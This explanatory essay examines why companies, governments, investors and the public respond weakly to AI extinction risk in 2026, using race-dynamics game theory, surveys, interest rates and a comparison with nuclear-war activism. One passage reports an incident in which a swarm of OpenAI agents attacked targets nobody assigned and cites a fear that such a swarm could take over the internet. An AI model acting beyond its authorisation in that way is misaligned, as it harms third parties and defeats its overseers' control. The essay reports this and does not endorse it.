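Most Americans want AI to slow down, and in the autumn of 2026 several of the people who build it said the same. By early December, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the White House had obtained a one-page voluntary accord. This response is weak, given that the industry's own staff have warned of extinction. Companies, governments and investors have different reasons for it, and not all of those reasons are indifference.

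### From the July statement to the November delay

Other insiders had objected before Coxon. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development across the industry. One signatory was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

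On September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much more sweeping bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a lower threshold than outperforming the best humans at nearly everything, and a court might have to decide whether models already on sale meet it.

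Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of racing toward AI that improves itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

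Their chief executive responded on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research itself, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

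1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

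Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right." Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing by posting this, and that neither man had defended the proposal in the days after President Trump attacked it.

On September 10, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). He was concerned about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. On September 14, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Geo News, *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'*, 2026).

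But two weeks later he persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump considered it "morally binding". It overlaps with Amodei's first step but leaves enforcement to the companies.

Anthropic announced its delay on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei explains that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

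The delay is much less substantial as a way to postpone the danger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

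Anthropic's other experiment, a planned 14-day wait before using a new model to help build better ones, may do more. Lifland estimates that applying this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

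### Why developers race when they would rather not

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the companies' position as a trap. They all appear to believe in the danger, but none thinks it can stop alone, because that would give the lead to whichever company worries least.

A simple game shows how the trap works. Suppose that two developers, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100 points if humanity survives. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of extinction is 4% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 30% if both do, and extinction is worth zero to each of them. Multiplying each share by the chance of survival gives the payoffs, with A's first:

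| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 48, 48 | 16, 64 |
| **A races** | 64, 16 | 35, 35 |

If B holds back, A gets 64 by racing and 48 by holding back. If B races, A gets 35 by racing and 16 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 35 each, with a 30% chance of extinction. If both had held back, they would have got 48 each, with a 4% chance of extinction.

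Both developers would vote for a rule that made them both hold back, though someone who saw only the racing might conclude that neither minded a 30% risk. The July statement fits this pattern, since the employees asked for tools to slow the whole industry and cited the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone.

An agreement changes the result if it leaves a cheater worse off. A gains 16 points by racing while B holds back, so a penalty of more than 16 would deter A from cheating. If inspectors caught only half of all cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 32. Fast detection could deter cheating even without a penalty. If B would notice at once and start racing too, A would end up with 35 instead of 64, so it would do better to hold back. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

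Whether a developer gains by racing also depends on how much it fears extinction. Suppose that each developer counts extinction as a loss of *E* points instead of zero. If B holds back, A gains 16 − 0.16*E* points by racing, which is positive only if *E* is below 100. If B races, A gains 19 − 0.1*E* points by racing, which is positive only if *E* is below 190.

So if *E* is between 100 and 190, each developer wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. They no longer need penalties, but each needs good evidence that the other is holding back. Business Standard reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI is considering a slowdown and hopes other companies will do the same, which seems to describe this situation. If *E* is above 190, a developer should hold back whatever its rival does.

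That last result is a problem for the companies. Extinction would kill eight billion people who have no share in the prize, so a developer who gave much weight to those lives would have an *E* far above 190. The race argument can explain why a company that fears for itself keeps going, but it doesn't justify continuing if the company claims to be acting for everyone.

The table may get Anthropic's effect on the risk wrong. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company at the front of the field makes the whole industry safer, because rivals copy its practices to attract staff and customers. If so, a careful company that held back alone could raise the risk. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

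Amodei's motives are also open to question. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when he proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in the lead can gain from rules that slow everyone, so the September essay is weak evidence of his sincerity. The November delay is somewhat better evidence, because Anthropic's competitors didn't have to match it. Coxon gave stronger evidence of his own sincerity by giving up his equity.

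The race between countries has the same structure, but compliance is much harder to verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Lifland thinks such a deal is probably necessary, because making superintelligence safe could take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If it takes a year, the United States might just be able to finish it before China catches up, but if it takes a decade, the United States would need China's cooperation.

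Trump's position is different because he says he doesn't believe in the danger at all. If the chance of extinction in the table were zero, neither side would have a safety reason to hold back, and an agreement would look like a way of losing. His argument about China would then be a reason to race, but there would be no dilemma. Even on his own terms, the argument doesn't rule out a short delay, since a country with a year's lead can lose six weeks and still be well ahead.

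### What researchers and policymakers believe

The race argument works only if the people building AI are worried. Many are, but the extinction odds quoted in September came from a few safety researchers, and the wider profession is less worried.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in early 2025. He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining power helps with almost any goal. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people seek them out.

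Researchers can worry about AI and still oppose halting its development. In a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70% opposed halting research toward human-level AI until there was a way to control it fully. In the Bryson Gillette survey later that year, 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. The questions differ, and full control is a demanding standard, but researchers do seem more willing than the public to go ahead without a guarantee. AI experts also expect more benefit from the technology. In a Pew report published in April 2025, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

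People closer to the most advanced systems expressed more alarm in interviews. In August and September 2025, Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They disagreed about when it would happen and how governments should respond. A year later, Amodei gave the automation of AI research as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

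These results make it unlikely that the companies act as they do simply because they don't believe in the danger. Axios quotes Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. He may be overgeneralizing from his colleagues, and we can't infer from 1,171 signatures what the employees who didn't sign think. But it would be strange for so many people to exaggerate a danger that reflects badly on their own work.

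Much less is known about policymakers. Sophia Hatz and colleagues published a survey of local American officials in 2025, though its data come from 2022 and 2023. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how likely national legislators think human extinction from AI is. Some lawmakers in Britain took the danger seriously enough to back ControlAI's campaign, but that doesn't tell us how many legislators share their concern.

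When national leaders discuss AI in public, they talk mostly about rivals. Geo News reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and named American models with advanced hacking abilities. His fear is about what the United States might do with AI, much as Trump fears what China might do. Leaders on both sides could sincerely hold such fears and still give little thought to extinction.

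### What interest rates could reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their behavior might be better evidence of belief than a survey. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish suggest looking at real interest rates (rates after inflation). People save in order to spend later, so they have no reason to save if they expect to be dead, and little reason if they expect to be enormously rich. If investors widely expected either, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise.

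In a standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

*R* = *d* + *h* + *γ* × *g*

where *d* is people's impatience, *h* is the annual chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *γ* is the curvature that Jones uses. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, a curvature of 1 and no danger, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. An annual extinction risk of 1% would raise it only to 4%.

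Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, as the model predicts. When they first made the argument, in January 2023, they concluded that markets weren't expecting either kind of AI revolution in the next 30 years.

Rates have risen since the start of the decade, but not enough to overturn that conclusion. Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded around zero in 2021 and about 2.5% at the end of 2025, but they had yielded about 4% at the turn of the century, when very few investors can have been thinking about superintelligence. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. If those releases had made investors expect doom or explosive growth, yields should have risen.

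This is good evidence that investors don't confidently expect an AI revolution, but weak evidence about whether they believe in a moderate extinction risk, because that belief would barely move rates. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, so if every investor agreed with him, real rates would rise by about one percentage point. Government deficits and aging populations can move rates by as much. Joan's 5%, spread over the rest of the century, would add less than a tenth of a point. Extinction risk alone would raise the yield on a 30-year bond by two points only if investors put the chance of extinction within those 30 years at about 45%.

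It is also hard to make money from a belief in extinction. An investor can bet that interest rates will rise, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her early enough for her to spend the money. She could instead borrow heavily and spend now, if a bank would lend to her, but she could be ruined if she was wrong. Some people who fear AI may even save more because they expect to lose their jobs before any catastrophe, and that would push rates down.

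We can learn even less from share prices about how seriously investors take extinction risk. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor can fully believe that warning and still rationally ignore it when choosing what to own. Suppose a share and a bond have the same price today. If humanity survives, the share will be worth $150 and the bond $110, and if it doesn't, both will be worth nothing. The share is the better buy whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

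The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, since companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Altman's decision to delay selling OpenAI shares to the public is more informative. He said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu adds that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Investors as a group make the race possible by funding it, but any one of them could sell and change almost nothing, because someone else would buy the shares. Each is in a position like Joan's with her $20 subscription, but has much more to gain by staying.

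### People who would welcome a successor

A small minority would not see AI replacing humanity as a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1999 that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning, has urged people to "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI".

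Sutton set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview:

1. No single authority or shared view runs the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

He concludes that control will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. At most, the argument shows that this will happen, not that anyone should welcome it. The first premise also depends on coordination failing, so a working treaty would make it less true.

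Some people say openly that they would be glad for AI to take over from humanity. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella advocates building a "worthy successor", an intelligence so valuable that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological progress, wrote in 2022 that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life".

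The philosopher Émile Torres calls such views pro-extinctionist. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. Moravec's machines would prevent final extinction but not terminal extinction. The book also sorts ethical views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, for instance if people suffer or die early. On further-loss views, the loss of everything that would have come later makes it worse. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

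Torres mainly criticizes how some technologists who promise to prevent human extinction define "humanity". They count digital descendants as human, so they could keep their promise even if every member of our species died out. Torres also objects that a few wealthy people would make this choice for everyone else.

The first criticism is a good reason to ask what people mean when they say they want humanity to survive. But the label covers very different proposals. A gradual handover in which everyone lives out a full life and chooses not to have children would be terminal extinction, but nobody would be killed, so it would not be extinction risk from AI in the sense of AI causing everyone's death. Many people would still hate the idea, but their objections should differ from their objections to a massacre.

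Nobody has measured how common these views are. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, recalls that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction thought it would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% thought it would be good. These figures come only from his own conversations, and even if they were typical, about nine in ten AI professionals would hold neither view.

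There is little sign that people who want AI to be humanity's successor decided what happened in the autumn of 2026. Amodei, Altman and Musk all described losing control of AI as something to avoid, and Trump denied that it could happen. Competition, money and disbelief can explain their behavior without any such wish.

The idea may have had more influence through Elon Musk, who hated it. Musk says that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, once called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life, and that their arguments were one reason he helped to found OpenAI in 2015. If that is true, Musk's fear that Page seemed relaxed about AI replacing humanity helped to create one of the main competitors in the AI race.

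## The argument that weak concern is a sign of cultural decline

Hardly anyone wants AI to replace humanity. Some critics of modern culture suspect a less dramatic but more common failing: people in rich countries no longer care enough about the future to defend it. Their argument needs three premises:

1. A healthy culture values its own continuation and acts to protect it.
2. Our culture values its continuation less than it used to.
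3. That loss is why people respond so weakly to extinction risk from AI.

The first premise is a value judgment that most people would probably accept. The second and third are factual claims, and few writers defend both. Most writers on cultural decline argue for the second without mentioning extinction, and nobody seems to have gathered evidence for the third.

### Who argues for what

*Cultural Drift as X-Risk* (2021), a blog essay, comes closest to making the whole argument. It describes how cultural drift, meaning change that no one person intends, could leave humanity with "insufficient motivation to save itself". This could happen without anyone advocating extinction, if people became less determined, perhaps because life was easy, until they could no longer resist a small group with other plans.

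The essay also considers an objection to the first premise, that each generation should be free to choose its own values, even if it chooses to die out. It replies that some cultures are simply wrong. The objection is easier to answer in the case of AI. A generation that stopped having children would be deciding mostly for itself, but if AI killed everyone, people who wanted to live would die along with those who didn't mind. The essay is much more tentative about the factual premises, and treats the loss of motivation as a possibility rather than something that has already happened.

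Cosmos Institute's *AI and American Nihilism* makes a fuller case for the second premise. It starts from interviews with Americans aged 18 to 23 by the sociologist Christian Smith for a 2011 book. When he asked about a moral dilemma they had faced, two-thirds could not engage with the question, and some brought up practical decisions, such as whether to buy a second cat litter tray. According to the essay, people are losing the ability to feel that some things matter more than others.

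It traces this worry to two nineteenth-century writers. Alexis de Tocqueville feared that citizens of democracies would become so absorbed in private comfort that they lost interest in governing themselves. A mild, protective state would then run their lives and keep them in "perpetual childhood", a condition now known as soft despotism. Friedrich Nietzsche imagined the "last man", who wants nothing beyond comfort and doesn't feel anything is missing.

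People like this might well ignore a warning about AI, since acting on it would be a nuisance. But the Cosmos Institute is writing about people who hand their judgment over to machines, not about extinction, and the idea of the last man doesn't explain apathy about extinction well. AI that killed everyone would end his comfort too, so a man who cares only about comfort still has a strong reason to fear it.

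Smith's interviews also can't show a decline, because nobody seems to have asked 20-year-olds the same question in 1950. And if Tocqueville and Nietzsche were right about their own times, the decline began before two world wars in which whole populations made enormous sacrifices. The Cosmos Institute replies that the West lived for a while off the "afterglow" of older beliefs, while war, work and scarcity kept people disciplined. That may be true, but it makes the thesis very hard to test, because whenever a society defends itself, one can say it is still drawing on older beliefs.

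The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat is probably the best-known writer on decline today. In *The Decadent Society* (2020), he used "decadence" to mean economic stagnation, institutional decay and cultural repetition in a society that is still rich, with low birth rates among the symptoms. He thought such a society could last a long time. In a later column, he warned that "normalcy and complacency will be fatal" and called for a defense of life "against extinction". He mostly meant the extinction of customs, institutions and peoples that are not carried on by later generations, not AI killing everyone.

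The conservative writer Brad Littlejohn, who quotes that column, calls people today "fragile, entitled, and complacent". Yet he thinks AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity, and expects something more like the crises of the fifth and fourteenth centuries. He also offers a simpler explanation for people's silence, that nobody wants to be "the weirdo banging on about AI risk". People who keep quiet for that reason may care a great deal.

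Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, offers a mechanism for the second premise. He thinks cultures evolve somewhat like species, so they need variety and some pressure that weeds out harmful changes. In his view, most of the world's cultures have now merged into a few, and peace and wealth let bad habits survive, so values can drift in ways that shrink a society. His main example is falling fertility. But Hanson has long doubted that AI will suddenly kill everyone, and he regards advanced AI as a kind of descendant of humanity, so he would not count calm about AI as a symptom of cultural decline.

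Some people who write about AI online make another argument, that humanism is already dead. They say modern states came to respect ordinary people because they needed soldiers and workers, so that respect will fade as drones and robots take over those roles. This may be a good reason to fear how governments will behave, but it doesn't give ordinary people a reason to value their own survival less. If anything, it gives them another reason to worry about AI.

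*Woe, the Humanity*, an essay Kotkin wrote with the political scientist Samuel Abrams, comes nearer to the third premise. It treats alarm about AI as part of a culture in which people "have lost faith in themselves" and see humanity as a problem. Its evidence includes climate activists who think human extinction could be good for the planet, the spread of euthanasia, and the weakening of family, church and neighborhood. Euthanasia is weak evidence, because someone can want her own suffering to end and still want humanity to continue. The activists are a small minority, judging by the 2019 study in which 78% of Americans said extinction would be bad.

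Prominent individuals can give a stronger impression of decline than surveys do. When Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he wanted the human race to endure, Thiel paused for a long time and answered "I don't know." The Spectator's *The real threat of AI is spiritual* rightly calls this disturbing, but one billionaire's hesitation is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. The editorial attributes politicians' slow response to Hollywood, arguing that so many films showed humans fighting robots that people now think of the danger as fiction. That explanation is also cultural, but it doesn't require anyone to have stopped caring.

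People who worry about decline disagree about which response to AI is healthy. The editorial quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who wonders whether a civilization that turns away from more intelligence might perish. Palladium's Landau-Taylor treats the fear of doom as a cultural habit. Weak concern isn't much evidence of decline if alarm, calm, building AI and refusing to build it can all count as signs of decline.

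### Births, trust, faith and hope

Testing the second premise directly would require decades of polls asking the same question, such as whether human extinction would be bad. Nobody seems to have run such polls, so writers on decline have no figure from 1959 to compare with the 78% and have to rely on indirect signs.

Falling birth rates are the most popular evidence that people care less about the future. American women had about 3.7 children each in the late 1950s and have about 1.6 now, and South Korean women had 0.72 in 2023. But the decision to have a child also depends on housing, work, contraception and finding a partner. If Joan doesn't have a third child because day care costs too much, she hasn't stopped caring about the future of the first two. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45% of Americans said that three or more children was ideal, the highest share since 1971, so many people want larger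 families than they have. American birth rates also began falling around 1800, when women had about seven children each, so if births measured concern for the future, that concern would have been declining for nearly the country's whole history.

Trust in government has fallen even further. In 1964, 77% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what was right most of the time, compared with 17% in 2025. Distrust could discourage action, because people see little point in petitioning a government they think is useless. But it doesn't measure how much people care about the future, since someone may distrust the government because she thinks it is careless with her children's lives.

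The decline of religion bears more directly on the thesis, since Tocqueville thought religion gave people aims beyond comfort. The share of Americans who belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque fell from about 70% in the early 1980s to 47% in 2020. But religions don't all teach that humanity must survive on Earth. In a 2022 Pew survey, 39% of Americans said they believed humanity was living in the end times. A believer might think that God will not let a machine destroy humanity, or that God will end the world soon anyway. Either belief could make her less worried about AI than an atheist who thinks this life is the only one.

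Hopes for the future have also faded. In a Pew survey published in January 2025, about three-quarters of Americans said today's children would grow up to be worse off financially than their parents. But people often make gloomy forecasts about things they love. Pessimism could still lead people to give up, but out of despair rather than indifference.

All four trends are real, and some may make it harder for people to act together. But none shows that people mind extinction less than their grandparents did, so the second premise remains unproven.

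### The fear of nuclear war

The Cold War allows a better test of the third premise, because pollsters asked Americans about nuclear war, another danger they thought could kill nearly everyone. If cultural decline explains why people who worry about AI do nothing about it, people who worried about nuclear war should have done much more in the decades before most of that decline.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans thought they would probably not survive one. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and most did nothing about it, not even sign a petition. This pattern had changed very little in forty years and varied little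 by age, income or ideology.

These people put the danger far higher than Joan's 5%, so their inaction is at least as puzzling as hers. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying and goes on with her normal life. Nobody would attribute the friend's behavior to the decline of the West. Some people call her brave and others say she is in denial, and her behavior alone doesn't show which is right.

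Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, found that many more Americans expressed fear of nuclear war when an interviewer raised it than named it when asked an open question about problems. The same gap exists for AI. In Jain's poll for The Argument, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, and a quarter of all voters thought so but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, close to the 6% of all voters who did.

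A cultural pessimist could reply that people have neglected every distant danger since 1945, as a long decline would produce. But some of this apparent neglect comes from the questions, because people can care about the future and still name current problems when a pollster asks about the present. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found that Americans rarely named global warming or the environment as the country's most important problem. When the researchers asked other people what would be the most serious problem facing the world in the future if nothing were done to stop it, those were the most common answers. A large majority also wanted the federal government to put substantial effort into future problems of this kind.

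Public concern about nuclear weapons also rose and fell much faster than a culture's basic values are likely to. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how fear of war filled films, novels and politics in the 1950s, then nearly vanished after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban in 1963. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention the following spring, and the group disbanded. By the early 1980s, one of the largest movements in American history was calling for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would agree to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons.

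| Year | Response to the nuclear danger | Births per woman | Trust in the federal government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | 64% name war as the most urgent problem | 3.7 | 73% (1958) |
| 1965 | 16% do so | 2.9 | 77% (1964) |
| 1982 | Nearly a million people march in New York | 1.8 | 33% |

Concern collapsed while trust was near its peak and families were still large. The biggest march came when trust and family size were both much lower. Three dates are weak evidence, but this pattern is nearly the opposite of what the third premise predicts.

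Boyer's explanation of the quiet years doesn't depend on people caring less about the future. Treaties made the risk seem smaller, although both sides kept building more destructive weapons. Tests moved underground, so people no longer read about radioactive rain in Chicago or strontium-90 in milk. Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists with their own vocabulary. Promises of cheap nuclear power and medical wonders made atomic energy seem benign, and President Johnson called nuclear power the "key to a golden age" in a 1967 speech. Each of these causes has an obvious counterpart in AI. In the last case, people now hear about cures for cancer from the same companies that warn of extinction.

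Boyer also rejects "psychic numbing" as a full explanation, because a constant feature of the mind can't explain why concern rises in one decade and falls in the next. Cultural decline is slow and moves in one direction, so it also can't explain a movement that grew from a single speech in 1979 to a million marchers in 1982.

Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how organizers planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the wider public, and only afterwards to bring the issue into elections. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put a freeze resolution on the ballot sooner, in November 1980, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. More than 2.3 million Americans signed the movement's petitions. In 1982, ten states put the freeze on the ballot and nine approved it, in votes that covered about a third of the electorate. President Reagan's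 officials had talked of fighting and winning a nuclear war, which gave people a new reason to be afraid. Media coverage fell quickly after 1983, and the movement had disappeared from public view by the end of the decade. By 2016, nuclear weapons again ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns, according to FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era*.

Fiske reports that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze. In September 2026, 77% also told Quinnipiac that AI companies should slow down or stop. The public therefore backs restraint about as strongly as it did then, but there is no campaign on the same scale.

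This suggests a more modest version of the decline thesis, in which Americans may care as much as they did in 1982 but have lost the organizations that turned concern into action. Every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the nuclear freeze, as did 25 national unions. Since then, church membership has fallen by about a third, and the share of workers in unions has halved to about 10%. This version is much more plausible, and it fits the small marches against AI. But if the cause is weak organization, it is a form of the collective action problem.

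Even that version needs some caution, because people can still mobilize in huge numbers without much help from churches or unions. Polls suggest that between 15 and 26 million Americans joined protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The campaign against extinction risk from AI is also young. The largest group opposed to nuclear testing formed in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, whereas the one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk dates only from 2023.

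A single shock rarely produces a movement. In November 1983, after weeks of publicity, the television film *The Day After* showed the aftermath of a nuclear war. Fiske found that people thought about nuclear war more often for a few weeks, but that the film had no measurable effect on their policy views. Congress and the White House did not receive a flood of letters. Coxon's warning in 2026 had a similarly small effect on what people did.

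### Parents, believers and other countries

If attachment to the future drives concern, people who are more attached to it should worry more about AI. Parents are an obvious group to check. YouGov found in spring 2026 that parents of children under 18 were more likely than other adults to feel hopeful about advances in AI (34% to 21%), to feel excited about them (28% to 13%), and to expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives (44% to 27%).

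This counts somewhat against the thesis, but YouGov's report on parents doesn't cover extinction, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of parents and other people on that question. Parents of young children are also younger than other adults on average, which might explain their enthusiasm. Comparing fathers with mothers is cleaner, because they have the same stake in the future. Fathers were twice as likely as mothers to think AI would be mostly good for parenting (24% to 12%), and something other than love of their children must explain that gap.

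If faith keeps a culture attached to its future, religious people should also worry more. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. gives further results from the Clearer Thinking study, which surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants read a description of superintelligence that mentioned the end of all life on Earth. Those who called themselves spiritual were more worried about superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.20. The study compared so many traits and dangers that several correlations would be expected by chance, but this one is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

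A correlation of 0.20 means that spirituality accounts for only about 4% of the differences in worry. Religiosity, which is closer to what Tocqueville had in mind, had no notable link with worry about superintelligence, but it was linked to worry about people forming relationships with AI. So religious people may object to AI for reasons that have little to do with survival.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) supports the same conclusion. More religious members of the public were more likely to favor regulating or banning AI that has experiences of its own, while more religious AI researchers were more likely to want governments to encourage it. Faith evidently doesn't affect everyone's views in the same way, even on a question that seems close to religion.

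Political differences don't fit the thesis well. American conservatives have more children than liberals on average and go to church more often, but by September 2026 liberals were considerably more worried about AI ending humanity. Age doesn't fit well either. If the culture has been losing interest in its future, the people who grew up most recently should care least. But adults under 30 were twice as worried as those over 65 in 2023, and the two groups were about equally worried three years later.

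Concern about AI also varies by country. South Korea and Italy both have very low birth rates, but in Pew's 25-country survey South Koreans were among the least worried about AI and Italians among the most. Anyone who blames calm about AI on a dying culture needs to explain that difference, though the survey is only a rough check because it didn't ask about extinction.

No study seems to have asked whether people who are hopeful about humanity's future worry more about losing it. They have more to lose, but they may also tend to expect things to turn out well. A survey could separate these two attitudes by asking how good people expect the next few centuries to be if humanity survives, and how likely they think survival is.

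### A cultural explanation without decline

Culture could shape people's fear of AI even if concern for the future has not declined. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked why Americans had become so afraid of pollution and technology while they were living longer than ever. They argued that every society faces more dangers than it can worry about, and that people pick out those that fit their view of how society should work, including dangers they can blame on institutions they already distrust.

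The theory sorts people into four broad types. Egalitarians distrust big business, so they readily believe its products are dangerous. Individualists like free markets and tend to see warnings as an excuse for regulation. Hierarchists trust experts and established authority, and worry most about disorder. Fatalists think outsiders control their lives, so they see little point in worrying.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people's concern will depend on who seems to be to blame for the danger. An egalitarian can easily accept that reckless billionaires might kill everyone. An individualist who loves their children just as much may hear the same warning and notice mainly that acting on it would give the government control over computers.

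The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested a version of this theory in a 2009 study of nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about. People with different worldviews gave similar answers when they had no information. After reading the same balanced account of risks and benefits, individualists and hierarchists became more favorable, while egalitarians became more worried. Kahan later found that people who knew the most science were the most divided about climate change. If AI follows this pattern, more publicity about the danger will divide the public.

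American opinion on AI seems to be developing in this way. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI could end humanity. In the Clearer Thinking study of October 2025, conservatives were less worried about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), the dangers that egalitarians care about most. They were no less worried about superintelligence. Less than a year later, after Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, YouGov found a 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on that danger too. A loss of attachment to the future can't explain such a fast change, and it would be strange if only conservatives had suffered one.

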